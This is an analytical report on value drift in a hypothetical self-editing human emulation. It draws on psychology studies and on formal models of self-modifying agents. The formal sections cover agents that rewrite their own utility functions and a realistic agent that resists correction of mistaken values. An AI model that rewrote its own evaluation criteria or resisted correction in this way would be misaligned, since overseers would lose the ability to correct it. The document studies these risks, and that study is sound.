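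Escalation of commitment would therefore probably remain, though the evidence for this is only moderate. Removing the social causes would probably not reduce it much, since people seem to escalate about as readily when nobody is watching. The form of escalation may change more. A manager with a failing division can usually only spend more money on it, but an emulation can try to repair a failed edit with another edit, and each repair makes a full reversal seem like admitting a larger mistake.

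## Habituation and craving

Habituation and craving can cause escalation without social pressure or self-justification. Both occur in rats, which have no reputation to protect or past to justify. Solitude would free an emulation from social pressure, but the emulation would still be subject to habituation and craving, even if it watched for its own excuses.

In habituation, a repeated stimulus produces a weaker and weaker response. People who move next to a railway line eventually stop noticing the trains. Unease at doing something wrong may weaken in the same way, until a slightly worse act feels no worse than the first one did. In craving, a person comes to want a rewarded act more and more, whether or not they still enjoy it.

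### Lying about jars of pennies

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people's lies grow as their emotional response to lying declines. Each volunteer saw photographs of glass jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner, an actor who had a poorer view, how much was in each. In one part of the experiment, accurate advice paid both of them best, so the advice showed roughly what the volunteer thought each jar held. In other parts, the volunteer would earn more if the partner guessed too high, and believed that the partner didn't know this. The researchers treated the amount by which the advice exceeded the volunteer's honest estimate as the size of the lie.

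The main experiment had 55 participants and 60 trials in each part. Participants exaggerated by £7.11 on average when lying paid them at their partner's expense, and by £12.84 when it paid both. In both cases the exaggeration grew over the trials. When lying would have cost them money, they hardly did it, and the exaggeration didn't grow. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that helped only the liar grew, while lies that helped only the partner stayed at about the same level.

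The follow-up makes tiredness an unlikely explanation, because tired people should have become just as careless when lying for someone else. Growing used to the money is also unlikely, because the volunteers got no feedback and knew that only one randomly chosen trial would count for their pay.

Twenty-five people in the main experiment did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. A lie of a given size came with a weaker response late in the session than early on. When the response per pound of exaggeration fell more from one trial to the next, the volunteer tended to exaggerate more on the trial after that.

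Engelmann and Fehr (2016) call the growth in lying "small but gradual" in their commentary, *The slippery slope of dishonesty*. They also point out that nobody measured the volunteers' bodily arousal or asked them how they felt, so the link between the scans and a fading bad conscience is an inference. Garrett and colleagues are similarly cautious about this link. The brain results came from few people and passed the usual test of significance by a modest margin. They are also correlations, since the researchers did not reduce activity in anyone's amygdala to see whether the lies got bigger.

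A 1964 study by Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané did interfere with arousal. Students who had taken and responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who had taken a placebo. Dampening arousal closely resembles what the mathematician did to its guilt. But students who respond to the drug may already differ from other students, so the comparison with the placebo group is not entirely fair.

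### Later tests of the slippery slope

Later experiments have had mixed results on whether lying grows with practice. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022), 40 people rolled a die in private 90 times and expected more money for higher numbers. Honest reports should average 3.5, but theirs averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so if anything they lied less as they went on. The researchers wondered whether this was because every roll counted towards the bonus. In a second experiment with 46 people, they made every roll count in some blocks and a single random roll in others, and found no reliable change over time with either method. The participants were also memorizing strings of letters, one of several differences from the penny-jar experiment.

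Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, found that the method of payment did matter. Their 76 students rolled a die 20 times. Lying became more common over the rounds when students were paid for one random round, but rose and then fell when they were paid for every round. In two further experiments, students were paid for every round, and lying kept rising only among those who had received little or no basic fee. In one of the researchers' analyses of the second experiment, however, the two groups' trends did not reliably differ.

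Wu and colleagues think that people lose interest in cheating once they feel well enough paid. They also discuss a 2015 study by Daniel Effron and colleagues in which people paid for all 20 rounds did not lie more until the last round. A 2019 review of 90 die-rolling and similar experiments by Johannes Abeler and colleagues found no clear trend in those with repeated decisions.

Lies have little room to grow in the die experiments because a participant can't report more than a six, whereas someone advising on how much money a jar holds can always add another pound. Even so, people seem to habituate to their own dishonesty only under certain conditions, one of which is probably that they still want more than they have. The mathematician meets that condition until the proof is finished.

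### Getting used to an edit

The volunteers with the penny jars told dozens of lies in a single session, while the mathematician made three edits over several years. Habituation usually wears off when the stimulus stops for a while, so any unease about editing itself would have had plenty of time to return between edits. An emulation that made a small adjustment every evening would be more likely to lose that unease.

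An emulation lives with the results of an edit every day, so it can habituate to them. If the mathematician hadn't edited out the guilt it felt on passing its family's file, the feeling might well have faded within a year or two, as such feelings do in people who have stopped telephoning a parent. The third edit may only have sped up habituation. A rule against editing guilt therefore wouldn't be enough to preserve it.

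The emulation could measure how strongly it responded to the file in the first year and restore that response whenever it weakened. A person can only stay away from something for a while and hope to be shocked by it again. But an emulation that no longer minded the file would see nothing wrong, and bringing the guilt back would take time away from its work. It would probably have to schedule the resets while it still felt guilty.

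Resetting could also do harm. Pleasures fade with repetition too, which is one reason people move on to something else. An emulation that kept resetting its enjoyment of a finished page would never get tired of it.

### Wanting and liking

We usually want what we enjoy, but Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that the brain handles wanting and liking separately, so craving is more than the memory of pleasure. They review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Liking is enjoying a thing when one has it. Wanting, in their sense, is the pull that the thing or a reminder of it exerts on attention and action, and it depends on dopamine.

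Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. In people, suppressing dopamine reduces wanting and leaves liking unchanged. Wanting can also occur without liking. When experimenters stimulated the amygdala of rats while the rats touched a rod that gave electric shocks, the rats returned to the rod repeatedly and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

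According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use makes the wanting system of susceptible people react more strongly to reminders of the drug, and this can last for years after they stop. How much they like the drug doesn't have to change. In one ten-year study, people who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more and more but went on liking it about as much as before.

Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory here, and other researchers give a larger role to habit or to the misery of withdrawal. Susceptibility also varies widely, and only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. An emulation therefore might not crave everything it finds rewarding.

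*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. That should reassure most people, but not an emulation, because its edits are artificial interference. The mathematician wanted to be less bored by its work. A simple edit could strengthen its desire to work, and it might then go to the proof every morning without enjoying it at all. Because it judged the edit by counting finished pages, it would have recorded this as a success.

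People with Parkinson's disease lack dopamine, and some of the drugs that help them move stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Other patients take far more L-Dopa, a standard Parkinson's medicine, than prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Patients who take too much L-Dopa don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

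A person in this state still chooses. Robinson and Berridge write that such a compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it." The person may resist many times and give in once. A drug user who gives in once may binge, but the drug eventually wears off. If an emulation gives in and edits itself, the edit stays in place until the emulation decides to undo it.

Craving also depends on availability. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight nears its destination, presumably because they know they can't smoke on board. The mathematician's editor, by contrast, is always available.

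### Patients who controlled their own stimulation

Patients who take too much L-Dopa still have to persuade someone to prescribe it. Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a weak current to a chosen part of the brain, can be adjusted more directly. *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical article on such treatments, explains that a remote control can switch the device on or off and change its settings. The current can affect mood as well as movement, and *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) documents a case on video. Clinicians normally decide how much control the patient has over the device. Three cases show what can happen when a patient has more control or asks for a higher setting.

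The earliest case comes from Robert Heath's laboratory in New Orleans. In 1972, Heath and a colleague described a young man, known as B-19, who could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button. He pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. The experiment was part of an attempt to change his homosexuality, and no ethics committee would allow it now.

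In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the stimulation also caused erotic sensations. She used it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic sore. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon afterwards demanded it back.

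The third patient had much less control over his stimulation. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins wrote in 2012 about a man receiving stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While his doctor was testing settings, the patient found one of the higher ones overwhelmingly pleasant, and they settled on a lower one. The next day he asked for a little more current so that he could feel a bit happier over the following weeks, but the doctor refused.

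It isn't clear how much the first two patients enjoyed the stimulation. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have suggested that electrodes like B-19's may have caused more wanting than pleasure. A person can keep pressing a button because each press makes him want the next. The woman's requests to her family fit this well, since she seems to have wanted the stimulation while also wanting to be rid of it.

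Such reports are scarce, and doctors tend to publish the most striking ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often people who controlled their own stimulation would turn it up. The scarcity also doesn't show that most people would resist, because most patients with implants have electrodes in places chosen to treat movement disorders, and a clinician limits what they can do with the remote control.

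*Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that clinicians may treat a sudden smile or burst of mirth as a sign that they have found a good setting, and that side effects often limit how high they can set the current. An emulation might be able to raise its mood without the side effects, and a solitary one would have no doctor to refuse it or relative to hide the controls.

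### A little happier each time

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a gentler version of this. Someone who can rewrite his desires finds the idea of permanent bliss unappealing. Then he has a bad day and edits his brain to feel slightly better all the time. After that edit, permanent bliss doesn't seem so bad, and he edits a little more.

Sotala adds that people would envy those who are never unhappy, and he worries more broadly that minds that discard their human traits will outcompete those that keep them. A solitary emulation has nobody to envy and no rivals, so only the private part of the argument applies to it. He doesn't explain in detail what would lead a person from one private step to the next, but several things could.

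Habituation could lead an emulation that has edited itself to be happier to repeat the edit. After a few months, the improved mood feels normal, an ordinary bad day feels as bad as ever by comparison, and the emulation responds to the same complaint with the same remedy. It could avoid this by preventing the improvement from fading. Craving could also lead to repeated edits if the first edit happens to strengthen wanting along with mood. Happiness may also change the standard by which the emulation judges the next increase, in which case it could keep raising its mood without habituation or craving.

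There is also good reason to expect the process to stop, because someone who feels better has less to complain about. The better-paid students in Wu and colleagues' study did not lie more and more. The man with obsessive-compulsive disorder is evidence for both sides. He already felt reasonably well and still asked for more, as Sotala would predict. But he asked for only a bit more, even though he had already tried a setting that was close to bliss. We don't know what he would have asked for a month later if the doctor had agreed.

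The effect of an edit depends a good deal on whether it increases liking or wanting. If the emulation only enjoys its life more, it should have less reason to make the next edit. But if it wants more, contentment won't stop it from editing again, because wanting doesn't depend on being discontented.

The emulated mathematician is more likely to end up craving the work, rather like the prisoner in Mandik's *Sliders* who walked himself to death on a whim. Bliss is probably a lesser temptation, since a perfectly contented emulation might stop working on the proof.

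The emulated mathematician could delete such a craving in an evening, which is an advantage over human addicts, many of whom want to quit but struggle to. But a drug user has reasons to quit that are hard to ignore, such as debts, illness and complaints from family. The mathematician's craving would lead it to write more pages, and nobody would be there to complain. It would therefore have little reason to delete the craving, even if that craving was doing the most to change its values.

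Habituation should survive in a solitary emulation, since it requires only repetition and a brain that works like ours. There is strong evidence that emotional responses weaken with repetition, but only mixed evidence that this makes people behave worse. Habituation should matter less for edits made years apart than for the neglect that follows them. The emulation could weaken it further with regular resets if it arranges them early.

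Craving should also survive, and it may intensify if edits act directly on the wanting system, because the emulation would have an unlimited supply of what it craved and nobody to refuse it. There is good evidence that wanting can grow without liking, but it comes mostly from studies of drugs and animals. The evidence on people who adjust their own brains is limited to a few unusual patients, none of whom could have deleted the craving.

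## When an edit changes the judge of the next edit

The woman who kept turning up her own brain stimulation could sometimes see what it was doing to her. An emulation could lose even that ability, because an edit can directly change the values and feelings the emulation would use to judge the next edit.

People have a mild version of this problem. A man who has had two drinks decides about the third less cautiously than he would sober. But by morning he is sober again and can regret the evening by his usual standards. If an emulation edits away some of its caution, the change doesn't wear off overnight, so it judges the next edit with less caution too.

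### Murder-Gandhi

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses it, even for a million dollars, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die.

Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by only 1%. Gandhi would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again. Suppose the original Gandhi would take five pills, because he is sure that he would keep to his ideals at 95% but not below that. But 95%-Gandhi is the one who decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he minds a little less about becoming more violent. If every version of Gandhi tolerates a further loss of 5 points, 95%-Gandhi takes five more pills,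 90%-Gandhi takes another five, and eventually he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

This outcome depends on each Gandhi measuring the 5 points from himself, which Alexander simply assumes. If each measured from the original Gandhi, he would stop at 95% however much money he was offered. A less pacifist Gandhi might still respect the original's reasons for stopping, as people sometimes keep promises they would no longer make. But because he cares less about pacifism, he would presumably tolerate losing more than 5 points of it, which would speed up the drift.

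Alexander also gives the example of playing a computer game when he means to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem more valuable than ten minutes of sleep, so he plays until 12:10. Then he faces the same choice again, and he is still playing at sunrise. Time changes his preferences here, as the pills changed Gandhi's. But the next day he can agree that he should have stopped at midnight, whereas Gandhi never goes back to being a pacifist.

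### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Some edits don't affect how later edits are judged. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes three things a system might change about itself. A rule governs what the system does, a modification mechanism changes rules, and an evaluation criterion determines which changes to keep. In neural network training, for example, the weights act as rules, the optimizer that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the loss function that scores the results is a criterion.

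The mathematician's editor is a mechanism, and its judge is a criterion. If the mathematician edits itself to recall theorems faster, it changes a rule and probably leaves the judge as it was. But Koch allows that one component can have several roles, and guilt seems to have two. It acts as a rule when it gets the mathematician to write to its family, and as part of the criterion when it makes the mathematician hesitate before an edit that would hurt them. When the mathematician reduced its guilt to stop losing working hours, it also unintentionally weakened one of its reasons for rejecting future edits.

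Koch calls a change "blind" if the system makes it without using any representation of what it is changing. In these terms, the mathematician's third edit changed a rule deliberately and a criterion blindly.

A system that knowingly revises its criterion faces what Koch calls the "evaluative lock". It has to judge the revision by some criterion. If it uses the old one, the new criterion's authority comes only from the old one. If it uses a different one, we need to know what that criterion is and how it relates to the old one. Koch concludes that any guarantee about self-modification is relative to a criterion that stays stable while the system judges.

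The emulation uses its current values to judge only the next edit, so a chain of approved edits can still end, as Gandhi's did, with values it would have rejected at the start.

Koch's framework is a classification, with no new experiments. Koch also treats deliberate revision of one's own criterion as a hypothesis, because nobody has clearly shown it in humans or machines. The nearest human cases may be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as having a child, which people can choose while knowing their preferences will change in ways they can't predict. People make only a few such choices in a lifetime, so we can learn little from them about a mind that could revise its criterion every evening.

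### What foresight can prevent

Formal models are useful because there is so little human evidence. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked what an ideally rational agent would do if it could rewrite itself in any way at any time. The agent receives some amount of value at each step and tries to maximize the total, giving less weight to later steps. What it would do depends on how it judges the future.

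| Type of agent | Values it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a rewrite will change its later choices? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The values it will have then | Makes no difference | It rewrites its values so that everything counts as perfect |
| Ignorant | Its present values | No | It is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present values | Yes | It makes only rewrites that are harmless by its present values |

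Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that any position satisfies perfectly. A hedonistic program would use the bug. A realistic program would leave its goal alone, because it would foresee that it would otherwise stop trying to win, which is a loss by its present values. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will choose as well as the first would have, judged by the first version's values.

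The mathematician made both of the other agents' mistakes. It lowered its guilt without foreseeing, as an ignorant agent might, that the review in the tenth year would then not seem pressing. More like the hedonistic agent, it also let its altered self decide whether to keep each edit. A trial month would reveal some side effects, but when an edit changes how the emulation judges edits, the version that decides whether to keep it is less likely to object.

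A realistic Gandhi would foresee the sixth pill and all the later ones, so he would refuse the first unless he could bind himself to stop at five, as Alexander recommends. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with mistaken initial values would resist correction, because it judges by present values, and it might even rewrite itself so that it could no longer learn better ones. A perfectly realistic emulation would be safe from drift, but if it started with the values of a twelve-year-old, it might keep them forever.

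### How small errors can grow

No emulated human would choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when a self-modifying agent has the right values but makes slightly imperfect decisions. They found that after t steps its loss could be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

Here ε (epsilon) is the most by which the agent's first choice, including its choice of what to become, may fall short of the best available choice. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, describes how much the agent cares about the future. If γ is 0.9, value one step later counts for 90% as much, and value two steps later counts for 81%. Each step is worth at most 1, so the whole future is worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, or 1/(1−γ).

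The loss is how much worse the agent at step t will do from then on than its original self would have done in the same position. "Min" takes the smaller of the two numbers because the agent can't lose more than everything.

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the largest possible loss grows as follows.

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 9.4 |
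| 67 | 10 |

Such a small error could lead the agent to lose everything. Suppose the agent can turn itself into a successor that will act perfectly for 66 steps and do nothing worthwhile from step 67 onwards. From the start, everything after step 66 is so far away that losing all of it counts as a loss of less than 0.01. This is within the agent's margin of error, so it might make the change. An agent that could not modify itself would reach step 67, see a large immediate loss, and choose again. The self-modifying agent can't do this, because it has replaced the version of itself that would have objected.

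Other imperfections don't grow this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong values, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience, its largest possible loss is the same at step 67 as at step 1. For example, an agent whose values are wrong by up to 0.01 at each step can lose at most 0.2 out of 10. Such an agent protects its slightly mistaken values from becoming any worse. In this model, a slightly selfish mathematician that always chose perfectly would stay slightly selfish, while one with the right values but imperfect judgement could end up with any values.

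The formula gives a worst case, not a forecast. To show that an agent could lose nearly this much, Tětek and colleagues construct one for the purpose. The successor that is perfect for 66 steps and then useless is similarly contrived. Ordinary errors would vary in size and might partly cancel out. Tětek and colleagues say their results don't mean every such agent will do this badly. They studied the worst case because they wanted to know whether anyone could guarantee that a powerful AI system would behave well, and a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

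The figure of 67 steps isn't a timetable either, because it depends on γ. If γ is 0.99, the agent cares more about the future, which is then worth up to 100 in total, and the loss can't reach that maximum until step 918. The model also leaves out much of what would matter to an emulation. It measures every loss by a fixed set of values, and the agent gets no direct pleasure or relief from changing itself and has no special knowledge of its own fallibility. Tětek and colleagues ask whether such knowledge would make the agent more reluctant to modify itself, though they note that its reasoning about its errors would contain errors too.

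The model does show why it is dangerous to give the distant future little weight when choosing what to become. The mathematician judged its boredom edit by a month's output, so it gave no weight to what came after. If each step lasts a month, even an agent with γ = 0.9 gives the month a year away more than a quarter of the present month's weight.

### A change of outlook by stages

Everitt's realistic agent judges every change by its present values, but people also consider how they would feel afterwards. Someone thinking of moving to the countryside may dislike the idea but expect to enjoy living there once she is used to it. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who choose their own worldviews and judge a possible future partly by their current worldview and partly by the one they expect to have. The weight each worldview gets depends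 on a trait the paper calls "mindset flexibility".

In their notation, the current worldview has weight λ (lambda) and the anticipated one has weight 1−λ. The person would judge entirely by her present values if λ were 1, like Everitt's realistic agent, and entirely by her future values if λ were 0, like his hedonistic agent.

Suppose the mathematician can put its family first or the proof first, or adopt a blend of the two outlooks. With invented numbers, a year is worth this much to it:

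| Outlook | If it writes the yearly account | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Family first | 5 | 0 |
| Proof first | 6 | 10 |

The mathematician starts out putting its family first, writes its accounts and gets 5 a year. Let λ be 0.8. If it switched straight to putting the proof first, it would stop writing. Its present outlook values that outcome at 0 and the new one values it at 10, so the switch is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. The mathematician refuses because this is less than 5.

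Now suppose it considers an equal blend of the two outlooks. Under the blend, writing the account is worth 5.5 and not writing it is worth 5, so it would keep writing. Writing is worth 5 under its present outlook and 5.5 under the blend, so it values the change at 5.1. That is more than the 5 it has now, so it accepts. It then considers the switch to the new outlook again. Not writing is worth 5 under the blend and 10 under the new outlook, so it now values the switch at 6. That is more than the 5.5 it has under the blend, so it adopts the outlook it had refused to adopt directly, puts the proof first and stops writing.

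This calculation assumes the mathematician looks only one step ahead. But Bernheim and colleagues prove that foresight wouldn't prevent the change in a case like this, where the new outlook would make it happier whatever it did. As long as it gives some weight to its anticipated outlook and discounts the future at all, it reaches the new outlook in stages. With the numbers above and a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas imply that the mathematician would give up about 40% of its family-first outlook at once, hardly change for more than sixty years, and stop writing in the 69th year. It foresees this from the start but accepts it because the end is so far away. The loss was also far away for Tětek and colleagues' agent, which failed to see it for that reason.

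The mathematician may not start to change at all if the new outlook would make its present life less pleasant. Suppose that someone who put the proof first would value a year with an account at 4, not 6. Blending in some of that outlook would then make the mathematician's current life slightly worse, so it would have no reason to take the first step. Bernheim and colleagues prove that a person in this position keeps her worldview if she gives it enough weight, and a λ of 0.8 is enough here.

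This condition may protect many people, because new values often make an old life less satisfying before they make a new one possible. It would protect an emulation less, since an emulation could edit itself to be more content while changing its outlook. The boredom edit similarly made the mathematician's existing days more pleasant.

Bernheim and colleagues offer their model as a possible explanation for a range of human behaviour. The model shows that drift in stages is compatible with careful choice, but we can't say how common such drift is until someone measures how much weight real people give to the outlooks they expect to have.

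### A remembered original

Gandhi could have stopped at five pills by comparing himself with the original Gandhi. An emulation could make this comparison a rule, but it would need to know what its original self was like. The following example, made up for this report, shows what might happen if it relied on memory.

Suppose the mathematician's care for its family starts at 100 points and each edit lowers it by 1 point. When judging an edit, the mathematician rejects any that would leave its care more than 5 points below the original level it remembers. If its memory is accurate, it accepts five edits and rejects the sixth, which would lower its care to 94.

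Now suppose that the mathematician justifies each edit by coming to believe that it never cared quite so much. After each edit, the remembered original moves 10% of the way towards the current self. After the first, the mathematician is at 99 and remembers starting at 99.9. After the sixth, it is at 94 and remembers starting at about 98.2. A seventh edit would leave it about 5.2 points below that remembered start, so it stops.

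If the remembered original moves 20% of the way to the current level after each edit, the mathematician keeps editing until it has no care left to lose. After fifty edits, its care is at 50 and it remembers starting at about 54. The next edit would leave it just under 5 points below the remembered original, so the judge applies its rule correctly and allows the edit. Every later edit passes for the same reason.

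| How far the remembered original moves after each edit | Edits accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 15% | 8 |
| 19% | 14 |
| 20% or more | No limit |

A small error in memory therefore does little harm, but a slightly larger one removes the limit. The threshold is one divided by the number of edits the judge would accept with a perfect memory, or one fifth here. A judge that tolerated a loss of 10 points would fail if its memory moved by 10% with each edit. Edits of half a point would have the same effect as doubling the tolerance if each still moved the memory by the same percentage, though a smaller edit may also need less justification.

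Murder-Gandhi corresponds to a movement of 100%, because each Gandhi compares himself only with the man he is now. The example suggests that a mind could slide all the way even if it remembered its earlier selves much better than Gandhi does.

Nobody has measured how far people's memories of their own values move after each step. The experiments on self-justification suggest that the attitudes themselves usually shift only a little. But the misremembering that Bem and McConnell found in students would be well beyond 20%. Those students, however, were recalling their view on a single issue, and people probably remember more accurately how much they loved their families.

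An emulation could also look up its original score in its log, but its interpretation of that score could still change. It might read that it had once rated its family at 100 and conclude that it used to be sentimental. In ordinary life, other people's memories help with this. The mathematician's sister would remember what he was like, and his edits would not alter her memory.

### Endorsement by the changed judge

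One might object that all this treats change as a kind of damage, when people usually endorse how their values have changed. Parents are often glad they came to care more about their children than about their careers, and few adults want their teenage values back. If the mathematician in its eleventh year is satisfied with what it has become, it may seem presumptuous to side with an earlier self that no longer exists.

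Drift is defined here by the starting person's verdict because any later endorsement of an edit comes from an emulation whose values the edit has changed. Everitt's hedonistic agent is the extreme case, since it rewrites its own scoring criteria to give itself the maximum score. In experiments on choice blindness, even people who hadn't edited anything sometimes defended choices they had never made.

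This reply proves less than it seems to, because the starting person's disapproval also comes from a particular judge. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* gives an everyday example of the problem. If a course of study may change which career you want, which preferences should you use to choose the course? Neither the earlier nor the later set automatically takes priority.

But endorsement is informative only if the person could have withheld it. People sometimes do withhold it. Many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and some former cult members are appalled by what they came to believe. A parent who is glad to have changed still has the feelings that would have made her unhappy if the change had been bad. The mathematician has turned down those feelings, so it would probably have approved of the outcome whether it was good or bad.

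The endorsement should therefore count for more when the change didn't alter the feelings a person would use to assess it. If the mathematician had kept its guilt and loneliness, spent ten years on the proof and decided that its family mattered less than it had thought, we would have some reason to trust its conclusion, even if the starting person would have been horrified. This would still be drift by the definition used here, but it might not be a mistake.

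The conference paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests looking at people's preferences about their own preferences, since these show which changes they identify with. An addict who wishes he didn't want a drug has such a preference. This would help with an emulation that had edited only its everyday wants. If the mathematician still wished that it cared more about its family, that would be good evidence that something had gone wrong. But this wish is also part of the judge. The mathematician lowered its guilt because the guilt was getting in the way of the work, and it might remove the wish for the same reason.

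Ordinary people change their own standards of judgment only slowly, temporarily or by accident, so this mechanism should be stronger in a self-editing emulation. It can operate without other people because it needs only edits that change those standards and some reason to keep making them, and the mathematician has both. Solitude makes it worse by removing everyone whose standards the edits can't change.

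The claim that this could happen has strong support, since the formal results hold whenever their assumptions do and the examples are easy to check. There is very little evidence about how fast or how far it would go, because no experiment has followed a mind that could rewrite its own standards. The danger also depends on which edits the emulation makes and how it judges them. An emulation that improved only its memory for theorems might never face it. One that used its present values to judge an edit's effects on its whole future before making it would be much safer than one that made the edit first and judged it by how it felt afterward.

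## Undo, saved copies and fixed limits

An emulation will sometimes misjudge what an edit will do, however far ahead it looks, so it needs protection against its own mistakes. People have very little such protection. Someone who has grown callous can't restore last year's feelings or ask last year's self for an opinion. An emulation might be able to do both, and its designers could also give it an editor that blocks certain changes.

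### Final and reversible choices

Besides repairing mistakes, undo could weaken self-justification, because people have less reason to make peace with a choice they can still reverse. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested this idea on Harvard students in *Decisions and Revisions*.

In their first experiment, students took photographs that meant something to them, made large prints of two and gave one away. Some knew the choice was final, because the other print was leaving for England immediately. The rest had a few days to swap. Everyone rated how much they preferred one print to the other on a 17-point scale, before choosing and again a few days later. Among the 25 students in the comparison, the preference for the kept print grew by more than a point if the choice was final and shrank by more than a point if it wasn't. Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the chance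 to swap to make no difference.

This result is less certain than it looks. The two groups differed in how much their preferences had changed since the first rating, but not detectably in how strongly they preferred their prints on the later dates. A chance difference at the start may therefore account for part of the effect. The students who couldn't swap may also have chosen more carefully.

The second experiment dealt with the problem of careful choosing. Sixty students ranked nine art posters, chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home, and only then learned whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, 29 of them ranked the posters again. A poster that the student had to keep rose by 0.71 places on average, while one that the student could exchange fell by 0.07. As Chen and Risen warned, the choice may have revealed a preference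 that the first ranking missed, but this should have affected both groups equally. However, the sample was small, and the rankings were a rough measure of what students wanted, since 12 of the 29 had chosen the poster they ranked lower.

Later studies support this. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three studies in which making a final choice brought to mind the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one, as dissonance theory predicts. The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016) says that earlier research "unequivocally" found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. That seems too strong for a small literature, much of it from one group of Dutch researchers. Gilbert and Ebert also admit that dissonance theory could have explained the opposite result, since someone who could have swapped and didn't has in a sense chosen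 twice.

On balance, undo probably weakens rationalization a little. It left the students less happy with their prints and posters, but an emulation needs a judge that still notices what is wrong with an edit. But noticing is unpleasant and takes effort. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports that reversible decisions stay on people's minds, use up working memory and increase regret. An emulated mathematician with a dozen open edits might declare them final or turn down its regret just to get back to work.

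### When nobody presses undo

Undo helps only if the edited mind wants to use it. In the photography experiment, only one student asked for a swap. The mathematician has even less reason to restore its guilt, because it reduced the feeling that would have made it want to.

Undo may also encourage people to take a first step they would otherwise refuse. Most people like being able to reverse a decision. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other people, 66% said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a similar preference in a 2015 study by Rebecca Shiner, though some of the people most intent on finding the best option preferred final decisions, to cope with their anxiety.

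The closest human evidence on how this preference affects behaviour comes from shops. In *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions*, Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016) combined 21 papers and found that generous return policies increase purchases more than they increase returns. Giving customers longer to return things reduced returns, perhaps because people put the errand off or grow attached to what they have bought. Removing one's loneliness is very different from buying a coat, but the mathematician could reason in the same way. It would probably never have agreed to lose its loneliness permanently, but it agreed to try a month without it and never ended the trial.

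The designers could instead make edits expire. After a month, the editor would automatically restore the old setting, and the emulation would then decide whether to repeat the edit. The mathematician would be lonely again when it judged the month's work. This is better than ordinary undo because it doesn't rely on the edited mind to start the reversal.

Expiry also has limits, because it restores the setting but doesn't undo everything that happened while the setting was different. The mathematician would keep any habits and opinions it had formed during the month, and it might miss the calm. If later edits built on the first, reversing only the first could produce an untried combination of feelings, such as the added impatience without the lowered boredom it was meant to balance.

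### An earlier self as reviewer

A saved copy can judge an edit without having lived with it. Suppose the emulation keeps the copy it made before its first edit and wakes that copy whenever it proposes another. The copy still has all its guilt and loneliness, and it has no later edits to defend, which gives it the advantage that a new manager has over the one who started a failing project. But it chose isolation, so it may be less impartial about whether the proof is worth spending decades on.

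An emulation that wakes a saved copy of itself is no longer strictly solitary while the copy runs. That may be worthwhile, but much depends on how the arrangement works.

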